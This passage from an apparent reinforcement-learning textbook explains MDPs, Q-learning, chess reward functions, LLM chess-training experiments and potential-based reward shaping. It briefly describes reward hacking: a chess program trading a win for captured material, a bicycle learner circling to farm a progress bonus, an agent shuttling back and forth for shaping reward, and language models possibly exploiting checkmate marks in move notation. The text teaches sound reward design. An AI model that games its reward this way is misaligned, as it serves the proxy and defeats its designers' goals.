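If some advantages are positive, they show where to improve the policy. Suppose the driver starts by always cruising. The state values are then 54.42, 60.83 and 53.16, and waiting at the stand has an advantage of −2.52 in A, 4.13 in B and 0.06 in C. The driver should therefore switch to the stand in B and C but keep cruising in A. Recalculating the values for this new policy gives a different answer for A:

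| Policy in A, B, C | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | Advantage of the stand in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, cruise, cruise | 54.42 | 60.83 | 53.16 | −2.52 |
| Cruise, stand, stand | 67.68 | 81.74 | 69.36 | 0.52 |
| Stand, stand, stand | 68.37 | 81.91 | 69.56 | 0 |

Waiting at the stand in A is a mistake for a driver who cruises everywhere else but an improvement for one who waits at the stands in B and C. Waiting in A helps mainly because it leads to B, which is worth about 21 dollars more to a driver who waits there than to one who cruises. An advantage therefore depends on the policy, and a learning program has to keep re-estimating it as its policy changes.

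This procedure of calculating values, switching to better actions and repeating is called policy iteration. Howard recalls working on it for about six months after the Sears catalogue project, which had used a slower method called value iteration. Value iteration starts with rough values and recalculates them until they settle. Howard suspected there might be a more direct way to find the best policy.

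The advantage is also useful when nobody can calculate the exact values. Some methods for training language models estimate it by comparing an answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question.

### Optimal values

Policy iteration ends with the optimal values V\* and Q\*, the highest expected returns that any policy can achieve. They satisfy a version of the Bellman equation in which the best action replaces the policy's action:

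V\*(s) = max_a Σ_{s'} P(s'|s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γV\*(s')]

Sutton and Barto point out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that an agent that knows V\* can act optimally in the long run by looking just one step ahead and choosing the action with the highest sum of reward and discounted value. The taxi driver who looked one trip ahead went wrong by comparing only the rewards. Adding the discounted value of each destination corrects the mistake, and the driver still has to look only one trip ahead.

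To choose an action using V\*, an agent still needs the probabilities and profits for each action. With Q\*, it only has to compare the values stored for the current state, which in town A are 68.37, 68.05 and 63.26.

Exact solutions are rarely practical for large problems. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its equations would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. Most programs therefore use approximate values.

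### The policy score J

A policy has one value for each state, and two policies can come out in a different order in different states. Take a driver who cruises everywhere except in A, where the driver waits at the stand, and another who cruises everywhere except in C, where the driver waits for a radio call. Their state values are:

| Policy | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand in A, cruise elsewhere | 48.70 | 57.03 | 49.76 |
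| Radio in C, cruise elsewhere | 50.12 | 56.01 | 45.91 |

The second policy is better for a driver who starts in A, and the first is better for one who starts in B or C. Skalse and colleagues rank policies by a single number, the average of the state values weighted by the starting distribution:

J(π) = Σ_s μ₀(s) V_π(s)

μ₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. If every working day starts in A, the scores are 48.70 and 50.12. If each town is equally likely, they are 51.83 and 50.68, and the order is reversed.

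In a finite MDP, some policy is at least as good as every other in every state, so no starting distribution can make another policy better than it. Waiting at the stand in every town is such a policy for the taxi. But the starting distribution matters when all the available policies are imperfect, as they usually are in practice.

An agent can also have a high J despite choosing badly in states it seldom reaches. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon played exceptionally well, but Sutton and Barto note that it might choose badly in a large fraction of all possible positions, as long as those positions never come up in games against experts. Such mistakes barely affect the expected return, but they could matter a great deal if the program started from an unusual position.

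### Counting minutes instead of trips

The scores so far count trips, as Howard's version of the problem does, and ignore how long each trip takes. Bricker adds waiting and driving times. In town A, for example, finding a passenger takes 15 minutes by cruising and 20 at the stand, and the drive takes 10 minutes within the town, 20 to B and 30 to C. A cruising trip from A takes 15 + 10/2 + 20/4 + 30/4 = 32.5 minutes on average, while a trip from the stand takes 41.25.

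Dividing the average profit per trip by the average time per trip gives the profit per minute, shown here per hour:

| Policy in A, B, C | Profit per trip | Minutes per trip | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, cruise, cruise | 9.20 | 34.0 | 16.24 |
| Cruise, stand, stand | 13.15 | 36.6 | 21.57 |
| Stand, stand, stand | 13.34 | 37.2 | 21.50 |

Waiting at the stand in every town is still best per trip, but the best policy now includes cruising in A. The driver earns less on the average trip but makes up for it by completing more trips. A process whose steps take different lengths of time is called a semi-Markov decision process. Bricker solves this version by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints.

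The difference is only seven cents an hour, and it depends on the times Bricker chose. If the wait at the stand in A were 18 minutes instead of 20, standing there would also be best per hour. The large loss from cruising in B depends much less on such details.

A taxi company that wanted to serve as many people as possible would prefer always cruising to either of the more profitable policies, because it carries about 1.76 passengers an hour, against 1.61 for always waiting at the stand. The table of profits is therefore not enough to determine which policy performs best. Someone has to decide whether the score is per trip, per hour or per passenger, and how much the future counts.

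### Learning action values from experience

The calculations above use the full table of profits and probabilities, which a new driver would not have. Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, estimates action values from the rewards the agent actually receives. The program keeps one estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action. After each step it observes the reward r and the successor state s', and changes the estimate for the action it has just taken:

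Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_b Q(s', b)]

The learning factor α, which is unrelated to the recycling robot's α, sets how far the estimate moves. The target, in square brackets, is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best action b in the new state.

Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 1/1.2, and the program currently has these estimates:

- Stand in A: 50
- Cruise in B: 66
- Stand in B: 72

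The agent waits at the stand in A and gets a passenger to B, with a profit of 2. The best estimate in B is 72, so the target is 2 + 72/1.2 = 62. The new estimate for the stand in A is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 62 = 51.2. All the other estimates stay the same.

The reward of 2 was the lowest possible from the stand in A, but the estimate rose because the trip ended in a town that already had a high estimated value. The update did not require knowing that three in four passengers from that stand go to B, or what the rewards for the other trips would have been. Over many trips, the destinations occur in the right proportions and the updates average over them.

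If all the estimates start at zero, the same trip has a target of only 2, and the estimate rises to 0.2. A cruising trip within A would raise the estimate for cruising to 1. Early in training, the program therefore tends to rate actions by their immediate rewards. The estimate for the stand in A can exceed the one for cruising only after the program has learned that B is a good place to be.

Once the estimates are correct, the targets for the stand in A are 64.98, 70.26 and 61.97, depending on the destination. These are the sums from the Bellman table, and their probability-weighted average is 68.37, so the updates no longer change the estimate on average. Individual trips still do. With a fixed α of 0.1, one passenger to C would lower the estimate by 0.64, which is more than the 0.33 that separates the stand from cruising. The ranking of the two actions would therefore keep changing.

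Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the optimal action values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the program tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning factors meet two requirements. For each state and action, the factors must add up to infinity, so that the estimate can move as far as necessary, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the random movements die out. Using 1 for the first try of an action in a state, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on meets both requirements, but a fixed factor of 0.1 fails the second.

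The proof represents each step as a card listing its state, action, reward, successor state and learning factor α. The cards are stacked in the order the steps happened, above a bottom card that holds the initial estimates. In a game played with this deck, a player who takes an action in a state searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the card's reward and moves to its successor state, with only the lower cards left; on tails, the player keeps searching down. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial estimate and stops.

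Watkins and Dayan show that Q-learning's estimates after n steps are exactly the optimal action values of this game with n cards. As the deck grows, the game's average rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real process, so its optimal values do too. Q-learning can therefore use the recorded steps in place of R and P, which are unknown.

The theorem applies when the program stores a separate number for each state and action. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly when the values are represented in other ways. Large problems need these other representations because they have too many states to list. The theorem also does not guarantee how well the program does while learning. The program has to keep trying actions it rates poorly, so it can collect less reward during training than its estimates suggest.

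### Reward, value and outside measures of success

In reinforcement learning, a state's value can be higher or lower than the reward for leaving it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a grid of 25 cells and a discount factor of 0.9. Any move from one special cell earns a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom edge. Any move from a second earns 5 and takes it to the middle of the grid. Trying to leave the grid earns −1, and all other moves earn 0.

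If the agent moves at random, the first special cell has a value of 8.8, less than its reward of 10, because the agent is likely to bump into the edge afterwards. The second has a value of 5.3, more than its reward of 5, because the agent is more likely to reach a special cell again than to lose much at the edge. Under an optimal policy the values rise to 24.4 and 19.4, while the rewards remain 10 and 5. The designer sets the rewards, but the values also depend on the environment, the discount factor and what the agent does next.

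A designer who confuses reward with value may put an estimate of value into the reward function. The points that chess players assign to pieces, for example, are rough estimates of how much each piece helps to win, not the goal of the game.

A return is also hard to interpret without knowing the reward function behind it. Sutton and Barto describe two ways to reward a program for balancing a pole on a moving cart. One gives +1 for every step on which the pole stays up, and the other gives −1 when it falls and 0 otherwise. If the pole falls on the 200th step, ending the episode, the first gives an undiscounted return of 199, and the second, with a discount factor of 0.99, gives −0.135. Both returns increase if the pole stays up longer, but they cannot be compared with each other. The number of steps the pole stayed up is a measure of success that anyone can check, whichever reward function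 the program was trained on.

For the Sears catalogues, the outside measure was what customers bought. Howard's best policy balanced the next season's expected profit against the effect of mailings on customers' later behaviour. The model predicted an increase of a few percent in profitability, worth several million dollars a year. That prediction was an expected return calculated with estimated transition probabilities, so errors in the estimates could have made it wrong. The company therefore first tried the policy on a selected group of customers and monitored their purchases closely. According to Howard, this test confirmed the policy, and the results for the full customer list later came close to the model's predictions.

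## Chess: points for captures or points for the result

The taxi driver earns something on every trip, but a chess player gets a result only once, after about 40 moves in a typical game. Someone designing a reward for a chess program can score that result or something earlier, such as captured pieces.

### Chess as a task for one player

An MDP has one decision maker but chess has two players, so here White is the agent and Black is part of the environment. The state s is a position with White to move, the action a is White's move, and s' is the position after Black's reply. If White's move ends the game, s' is the terminal state.

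A chess state must record more than where the pieces are. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) also includes whose turn it is and whether the kings and rooks have moved, which affects castling. He adds the last move, because an "en passant" capture must immediately follow the other pawn's move, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, because fifty moves without either allow a draw.

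Shannon left out the rule that repeated positions can end the game in a draw. Applying that rule requires a record of earlier positions. In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), language models played chess against one another, and games often ended in draws by repetition until the prompts included the last ten moves.

Chess has no chance events, so the transition probabilities P(s'|s, a) describe only how the opponent replies. Against a program that always gives the same reply to the same position, every probability is 0 or 1. If the opponent learns and changes its play, the probabilities change too, and a move that was good may no longer be good.

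### Two reward functions

The capture function adds the values of the pieces White takes on a step and subtracts the values of the pieces Black takes in reply. It uses the standard values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The result function gives +1 if White wins, −1 if White loses, and 0 for a draw and for every step before the end. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the result function's rewards as the natural ones for chess.

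The capture function and the result function both depend on s', the position after Black's reply. If White takes Black's queen and Black takes White's in return, the capture function gives 9 − 9 = 0. If the step ended before the reply, the function would give White 9 points for an even trade.

Every game ends, so the discount factor can be 1. A policy's score under the result function is then its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. A draw counts as halfway between a win and a loss, so a policy that wins 60% of its games and loses 40% scores 0.2, while one that wins 30% and draws the rest scores 0.3. A player who has to win the last game to take a tournament would prefer the first policy, and would need a function that gives +1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

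### A won game that scores −7

The two functions can disagree completely about a game. In this one, White sets an old trap named after the French player Legall de Kermeur:

1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.Bc4 Bg4 4.Nc3 g6 5.Nxe5 Bxd1 6.Bxf7+ Ke7 7.Nd5 mate

N stands for knight, B for bishop and K for king, and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. An x marks a capture and a + marks a check. After move 4, Black's bishop on g4 attacks White's knight, and White's queen is behind it on the same diagonal. White moves the knight anyway, taking a pawn, and Black takes the queen. White's bishop then gives check, Black's king has only one legal move, and White's other knight gives checkmate.

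| Step | White's move | Black's reply | Capture function | Result function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e4 | e5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Nf3 | d6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Bc4 | Bg4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Nc3 | g6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Nxe5 | Bxd1 | 1 − 9 = −8 | 0 |
| 6 | Bxf7+ | Ke7 | +1 | 0 |
| 7 | Nd5 mate | – | 0 | +1 |
| Total | | | −7 | +1 |

If White instead won a single pawn and later got checkmated, with no other captures, the capture function would give +1, eight points more than it gives for this victory.

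Black could also have declined the queen and taken the knight with the d-pawn. Step 5 would then score 1 − 3 = −2, but White's queen could take the undefended bishop on g4 for +3, leaving White a pawn ahead. So 5.Nxe5 is good against either reply. A program trained on the capture function could still learn to play it against opponents who take the knight, but it would learn to avoid the move against opponents who take the queen, even though taking the queen gives White a forced win.

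Checkmate captures nothing, so it earns 0, and it ends the game, which prevents further captures. If White can mate at once while Black still has five undefended pawns, the capture function gives a higher total for taking the pawns first.

Sutton and Barto warn against exactly this kind of reward. A chess program, in their view, should get its reward only for winning, and nothing for subgoals such as taking pieces or controlling the centre. Otherwise it might find a way to take pieces even at the cost of losing the game. (A later section covers other cases of this kind, known as reward hacking.)

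Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s came close to making material the goal. It received no reward for winning. Samuel gave piece advantage a large fixed weight in the program's evaluation and let the program adjust the other weights by playing against itself. Piece advantage is closely correlated with winning in checkers, and the program came to play fairly well. However, it sometimes got worse during long runs of self-play, and Samuel had to set its largest weight back to zero. One possible reason for the decline is that the method did not tie the program's evaluations to who won.

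### Adding a large bonus for winning

If the reward keeps the points for captures and adds a much larger bonus for winning, training can still favour a policy that wins less often. Suppose the bonus is 100. A policy that wins 60% of its games and on average finishes with level material scores 0.60 × 100 = 60 per game. A policy that wins 55% and on average finishes ten points ahead scores 0.55 × 100 + 10 = 65.

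A larger bonus corrects the order of these two policies:

| Policy | Bonus of 100 | Bonus of 200 | Bonus of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 60%, level material | 60 | 120 | 600 |
| Wins 55%, ten points ahead | 65 | 120 | 560 |

But a win bonus does not correct the order of every pair of policies. If the bonus is W, one point of material is worth as much as an extra 1/W in the chance of winning. That is one percentage point when W is 100 and 0.1 percentage points when W is 1,000, and it never reaches zero. However large W is, a policy that wins with probability 0.55 + 5/W and finishes level on material scores 0.55W + 5. A policy that wins less often, with probability 0.55, but finishes ten points ahead on material scores higher, at 0.55W + 10. Policies can include random choices, so their chances of winning can be as close together as this example requires.

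A bonus of 100 for winning can be too small in reinforcement learning, which compares averages over many games. An agent that wins 55% of its games gains only 55 points per game on average from the bonus. The bonus is large enough for comparing single games. Each side starts with 39 points of material, so if no pawn promotes, the total from captures lies between −39 and +39, and any bonus above 78 makes every won game score higher than every game that White fails to win. Shannon used the same idea in a formula for evaluating positions, which gave the king a value of 200, more than all the other terms together. This works because Shannon's program compares definite positions at the end of a line of moves.

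Against any fixed opponent, a large enough finite bonus for winning ensures that the policy with the highest expected reward also wins as often as possible. There are finitely many policies without random choices, so there is a smallest nonzero gap between their chances of winning, and a large enough bonus outweighs any difference in material across that gap. Nobody can calculate this gap for chess. Even with a bonus that large, training could still favor whichever of two imperfect policies wins less often.

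A very large bonus also defeats the purpose of scoring captures, which was to give the program useful information before the game ends. With a bonus of 100 and a 60% chance of winning, the standard deviation of the bonus from game to game is about 49 points, more than five queens are worth. With a bonus of 10,000, it is about 4,900, and this variation hides the effect of the points for captures. The next section explains how to add material points without changing the best policy.

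### Piece values as estimates of winning chances

A player who is a queen ahead usually wins, so captures help predict the result of a game. In reinforcement learning, such predictions belong in the value function rather than the reward function.

In Shannon's paper, an exact evaluation function would give a chess position +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether perfect play on both sides leads to a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. This score is the position's optimal value under the result function when the opponent also plays perfectly. Calculating it from the starting position would mean following about 10¹²⁰ possible games, which Shannon estimated would take more than 10⁹⁰ years at a million games a second.

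Shannon therefore proposed an approximate formula, in which a position's score is White's total minus Black's. Each side's total is the sum of its pieces' traditional values and the 200 for its king, minus 0.5 for each weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated), plus 0.1 for each legal move the side has. Shannon described the weights 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates, and said that rules like these have only statistical validity and that each probably has exceptions in particular positions.

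In the trap, the material terms add up to −8 after Black takes the queen, although White can force mate in two moves. Shannon warned that the formula should only be applied when no exchange or combination is in progress. The program was to follow the moves to a quieter position and evaluate that one. It would then choose the move with the highest score after Black's best reply. In Shannon's example, those scores are +1, −7 and −6 for White's three moves, so the program picks the first.

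When piece values are used this way, a wrong value leads to an occasional bad move but does not change what counts as winning. A learning program can also correct it. Suppose a program trained on the result function starts with estimates based on material and rates the position after 5…Bxd1 at −0.9. If it wins every game from there and moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward each result, the estimate rises to −0.71 after one game and is above zero after seven. Under the capture function, the reward for step 5 stays at −8 however many games the program plays.

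DeepMind's program AlphaZero shows that a learner can work out piece values for itself. It learned chess by playing against itself, with only the results as reward. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) took 10,000 positions from its games and fitted a simple linear model that predicted the result from the difference in the number of each piece. With a pawn set to 1, the model gave these values, shown here beside the traditional ones:

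| Piece | Traditional value | Estimate from AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3.05 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.33 |
| Rook | 5 | 5.63 |
| Queen | 9 | 9.5 |

The same work estimated piece values for variants of chess. Banning castling changed the values little, but giving pawns more ways to move changed them considerably. The goal in every variant was still to win, but the new rules changed how much each piece helped a player do so, as one would expect if piece values are estimates of winning chances.

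*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used the same kind of piece counts to predict the output of AlphaZero's value function at different stages of training. The weights on the pieces moved toward the conventional values and were close to them after 128,000 training steps.

Fixed piece values are rough even as estimates. *PAWN* (2026) derived piece values from how much an engine's evaluation changes when a piece is missing, and put the rook at 3.77 pawns and the queen at only 5.14. According to the paper, this is because once a player is a knight or bishop behind, further losses change the expected result less and less. The capture function still gives 9 points for a queen whether the game was level or already won.

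### Using an expert's estimates as the reward

If a good estimate of winning chances is available, a designer can use it to score each move directly. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, tested this on the language models Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They took 19,200 positions from puzzles on the chess site Lichess, each with a known best move. Each prompt described the position and listed the legal moves, and the model wrote out its reasoning and named a move.

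Researchers compared two reward functions on chess puzzles. The sparse one gave 1 if the move matched the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. The dense one gave the estimated chance of winning after the move, so a move with a 67% chance earned 0.67. The estimate came from a separate network trained on 15 billion moves that the chess engine Stockfish had scored. Both reward functions also gave up to 0.1 for correct formatting and another 0.1 for writing in English.

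The dense reward is an action value used as a reward, which would normally be a mistake. If a program received its chance of winning as a reward after every move of a full game, it would get about 95 for holding a 95% winning position for 100 moves, but only about 1 for checkmating immediately. Hwang and colleagues avoided this problem because each training episode was a single move. There were no later rewards, so the model got the highest reward by choosing the move that the network rated highest.

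The dense reward generally worked better than the sparse reward. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B failed to learn at all with the sparse reward. The test used 10,000 other puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move matched the solution. This standard is closer to the sparse reward than to the dense one, so the test did not favour the dense reward.

The sparse reward may have failed because of how the training method used it. For each position, the model wrote eight answers, and the method compared each answer's reward with the group's average. If all eight moves were wrong, they all earned 0, and the comparison gave no information about which move was better. With 30 legal moves, a model that guessed at random would miss the solution all eight times in about 76% of positions. Even when all eight moves were wrong, the dense reward gave a poor move a higher score than a terrible one.

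Another way around this, besides denser rewards, is to narrow the list of allowed moves. In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also scored each move with a chess engine and gave a fixed penalty for answers not on the list. If none of the answers contained the engine's best move, they removed the moves already tried from the list and asked again. This improved both puzzle solving and full-game play over the baselines they tested.

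Even with the dense reward, Hwang and colleagues' models levelled off at solving 25 to 30% of puzzles. The network that supplied the rewards solves 95.4%, so the quality of the reward probably did not cause the limit. Hwang and colleagues attribute it to a lack of chess knowledge. When they gave the original models a position and up to five moves to follow, none ever described the resulting position correctly. Training on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 did not raise the limit. These were small models from 2024, and the limit does not apply to language models in general. In tests by Liu and colleagues, o3 solved 55.6% of a different set of Lichess puzzles.

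Some of the puzzle score may also reflect a hint in the prompt. The list of legal moves used standard chess notation, which marks checkmate with a # sign. Zhang and colleagues point out that such marks can reveal which moves are good, and they used a notation without them. In one answer that Hwang and colleagues print, the trained 3B model correctly chose a move marked #, although its reasoning placed the black king in the centre of the board when it was in the corner. When they switched to the notation without marks, performance fell sharply. They suggest that the models had seen less of that notation before, but the missing hints could also have contributed.

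### Weighted parts in ChessArena

In their own training experiment, Liu and colleagues combined three rewards: 0.1 for an answer in the right format, 0.3 for a legal move, and 0.6 for one of Stockfish's top three moves.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| One of the top three moves | 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Any other legal move | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 |
| An illegal move in the right format | 0.1 |
| No readable move | 0 |

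Here too, each episode was one move, because Liu and colleagues had too little computing power to train on full games. They argue that Stockfish's ratings already account for many later moves.

Points for a legal move reward a subgoal, but they are safer than points for captures because every top move is also legal, so a single answer never has to give up one to get the other. The two can still conflict when the model is unsure, as happened with the bonus for winning. A safe legal move earns 0.4 for certain. A riskier answer that has a 30% chance of being a top move, and is otherwise illegal, earns 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 on average. The riskier answer earns more on average only if its chance of being a top move is above one in three. A designer may want this preference for safe moves, because a model that repeatedly fails to give a legal move in ChessArena forfeits the game.

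The smaller rewards were important for learning. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only top moves, training quickly collapsed, probably because rewards were too rare. When they gave 0.2 for a legal move and 0.8 for a top move, but nothing for format, the average reward fluctuated without a clear trend. It rose steadily only when they rewarded all three.

The model, Qwen3-8B, had first gone through supervised training on chess discussions and on moves from stronger models. It then chose a top-three move in 23.4% of test positions when given a list of legal moves, compared with 14.8% for random play. Reinforcement learning on 56,000 positions raised this to 40.2%. The share of legal moves fell from 96.9% to 92.9%, but under the reward's weights the extra top moves added about 0.10 to the average reward, while the lost legal moves subtracted about 0.01.

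Liu and colleagues also tried a reward based on a move's rank among all the legal moves. With 30 legal moves, the best move earned only 0.13 more than the fifth best, whereas the three-part reward separated them by 0.6. The model trained this way chose a top-three move in just 12.7% of positions. It had only 10,000 training positions, so comparing this result with 40.2% is not fair. But a shortage of data does not easily explain why the model did much worse than the 23.4% it started from. Liu and colleagues suspect the reward gave the model too little incentive to find the very best moves.

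Hwang and colleagues also tried a rank-based reward, which ended up working about as well in their experiment as one based on the estimated chance of winning. The two experiments used different models, training data and tests, so they do not settle how finely a reward should grade moves.

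## Changes to the numbers that keep the best behaviour the same

Designers often want to change a reward function without changing the task, for instance to give a chess program feedback before the game ends. They can do this because many reward functions rank policies in the same order. For example, the taxi driver's best policy is the same whether the table lists profits in dollars or in cents.

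Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that two kinds of change to the rewards never alter the best policies, whatever the environment. The first is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The second is adding a bonus when the agent makes progress and subtracting it again if the agent loses that progress or the episode ends. Adding the same constant to every reward, however, can change the best policy.

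### Multiplying every reward

If a designer multiplies every reward by a positive constant c, every return, value, advantage and policy score becomes c times as large, and the order of the policies stays the same. A negative constant reverses the order, so the worst policy becomes the best. The constant has to apply to all the rewards. If the designer doubled only the recycling robot's reward for cans, the penalty for a rescue would equal the reward for one and a half cans instead of three.

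Scaling preserves the ranking, but it can still change how a program behaves. Some methods pick actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A(s, a) is the action's advantage under an optimal policy and β sets how strongly the method favours better actions. In town A, the taxi driver's advantages are 0 for the stand, −0.33 for cruising and −5.12 for the radio. With β = 1, the driver waits at the stand 58% of the time and cruises 42%. If rewards are counted in cents instead, the advantage of cruising becomes −33 and the driver almost never cruises. Dividing β by 100 would restore the original behaviour. Theorem 3.3 of Skalse and colleagues lists the changes that always preserve these probabilities, and scaling is not among them.

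### Adding the same amount to every reward

In a discounted task that never ends, adding c to every reward adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every return. If the city paid the taxi driver a subsidy of $3 a trip, the value of every policy would rise by 3 × 6 = 18 dollars from every town. For example, always waiting at the stand would be worth $86.37 from town A instead of $68.37.

The subsidy could change which policy earns the most per hour, because a driver who makes shorter trips collects it more often. With a subsidy of $50 a trip, always cruising would earn more per hour than the two policies that beat it without the subsidy.

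The same problem arises when episodes can vary in length. The maze robot receives −1 per step, so adding 2 gives it +1 per step. The three-step escape then earns +3 and the five-step run earns +5, so the slower run is better. The robot does best by never leaving, since its total then grows without limit. Discounting does not solve this. With γ = 0.9, driving into a wall for ever earns 10, while the quickest escape earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Under the original reward, these totals are −10 and −2.71, so escaping is better.

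The ranking changes because the robot receives the extra 2 only until the episode ends. Without discounting, adding a constant c to every reward adds cT to the total for a run of T steps, so a positive c favours longer episodes and a negative c favours shorter ones. The ranking stays the same if every episode has the same length.

Adding a small negative constant can also change the best behaviour. Suppose a designer subtracts 0.01 per move from a chess program's reward to stop it from wasting moves. In a bad position, the program can lose in 5 moves or defend for 60 moves with a 20% chance of a draw. Under the result function, defending is better, at −0.8 against −1. With the subtraction, defending scores −0.8 − 0.6 = −1.4 and losing quickly scores −1.05, so losing quickly becomes the better choice.

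### The bicycle that rode in circles

A bonus for progress can go wrong in a similar way. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Shaping means adding rewards that guide the learner. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

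These circles earned a high return. If the goal is far away, a lap with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back. The program collected the bonus in the first half of every lap and lost nothing in the second half.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's 2016 lecture on the 1999 paper of the same name, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row that lead to a goal. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the move to the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. Moving forward now gives 2 and moving back still gives −1, so each trip back and forth adds 1 to the agent's total. Without discounting, the agent can always increase its total by making another trip before it reaches the goal.

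The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 from the reward for every move away from the goal. A move forward then gives a reward of 2 and a move back gives −4. The total is −2, the same as for the two moves before the designer added the bonus.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives a number for each state. The shaped reward is

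R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The term added to the reward is the change in potential from one state to the next, with the next state's potential multiplied by the discount factor. In Klassen's example, the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9.

Over a whole run, almost all the added terms cancel. For three steps, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

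The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. In a longer run, the sum is likewise the discounted last potential minus the first. The last term is zero if the run ends in a terminal state, where Φ is zero, and it shrinks to zero if the task never ends and γ is below 1. The sum is −Φ(s₀) in both cases.

Shaping therefore lowers the return of every run by the potential of its starting state, which the agent cannot influence. Every value V(s) and action value Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s), so the advantages don't change. Every policy's score J falls by the same amount, the average of Φ over the starting distribution, so the ranking of policies doesn't change either, even among the bad ones.

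The proof in Klassen's lecture uses the Bellman equation to establish the result for optimal policies. It subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q\*, then adds and subtracts γΦ(s') inside the average. This gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it leaves the best action unchanged.

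The same rule makes it safe to add a constant c to every reward in an endless task. This is potential-based shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, since γΦ − Φ = c. In the maze, the exit is a terminal state and must have a potential of zero. With γ = 0.9 and c = 2, every other cell has a potential of −20, and the step that leaves the maze gets an extra 20 instead of an extra 2. The quickest escape then earns rewards of 1, 1 and 19, for a return of 17.29, which is more than the return of 10 for staying inside.

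Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus that is not a difference of potentials changes the best policy for some transition probabilities and rewards. In a particular MDP, such a bonus may leave the best policy unchanged. If the taxi driver received a bonus of ten cents each time for cruising in town A, waiting at the stand would still be best, because cruising there has an advantage of −0.33, but a bonus of fifty cents would change the best policy.

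### Choosing the potential

Any choice of Φ preserves the ranking, but some choices help learning much more than others. The ideal potential is V\*, which for the taxi is 68.37 in town A, 81.91 in B and 69.56 in C. The shaped profit on a trip from the stand in A is then −3.39 for a passenger to A, 1.89 for one to B and −6.40 for one to C, which averages to zero. The average is −0.33 for cruising and −5.12 for the radio. These averages are the advantages, so a driver who looked only at the average reward on the next trip would now choose correctly.

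A designer who knew V\* would not need to train anything, so in practice Φ is an estimate of V\*. One experiment in Klassen's lecture uses a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, a reward of −1 per step, and moves that go in a random direction one time in five. A move toward the goal makes about 0.8 cells of progress on average, so the number of steps left is roughly the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential is minus that number. A step closer to the goal then earns −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, and a step away earns −1 − 1.25 = −2.25.

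In another experiment, the agent must collect numbered flags in order before it reaches the goal. If t is a rough estimate of the steps needed for the whole task, and the agent has completed n of the five subgoals, the potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5. The agent gains t/5 for each subgoal it completes. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, potentials based on distance and subgoals can substantially reduce learning time.

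Shaping affects Q-learning in the same way as better initial estimates. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner starting with Q(s, a) = Φ(s) and receiving the original rewards makes the same updates as one receiving the shaped rewards. Under a broad class of policies, the two learners also behave the same way.

In the taxi example, let Φ be 60 in town A and 72 in town B, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1/1.2 as before. The table gives the estimates after one trip from the stand in A to B, with a profit of 2, and one cruising trip within A, with a profit of 10.

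| Learner | Stand in A | Cruise in A |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, estimates start at 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Shaped rewards, estimates start at 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Original rewards, estimates start at Φ | 60.2 | 60 |

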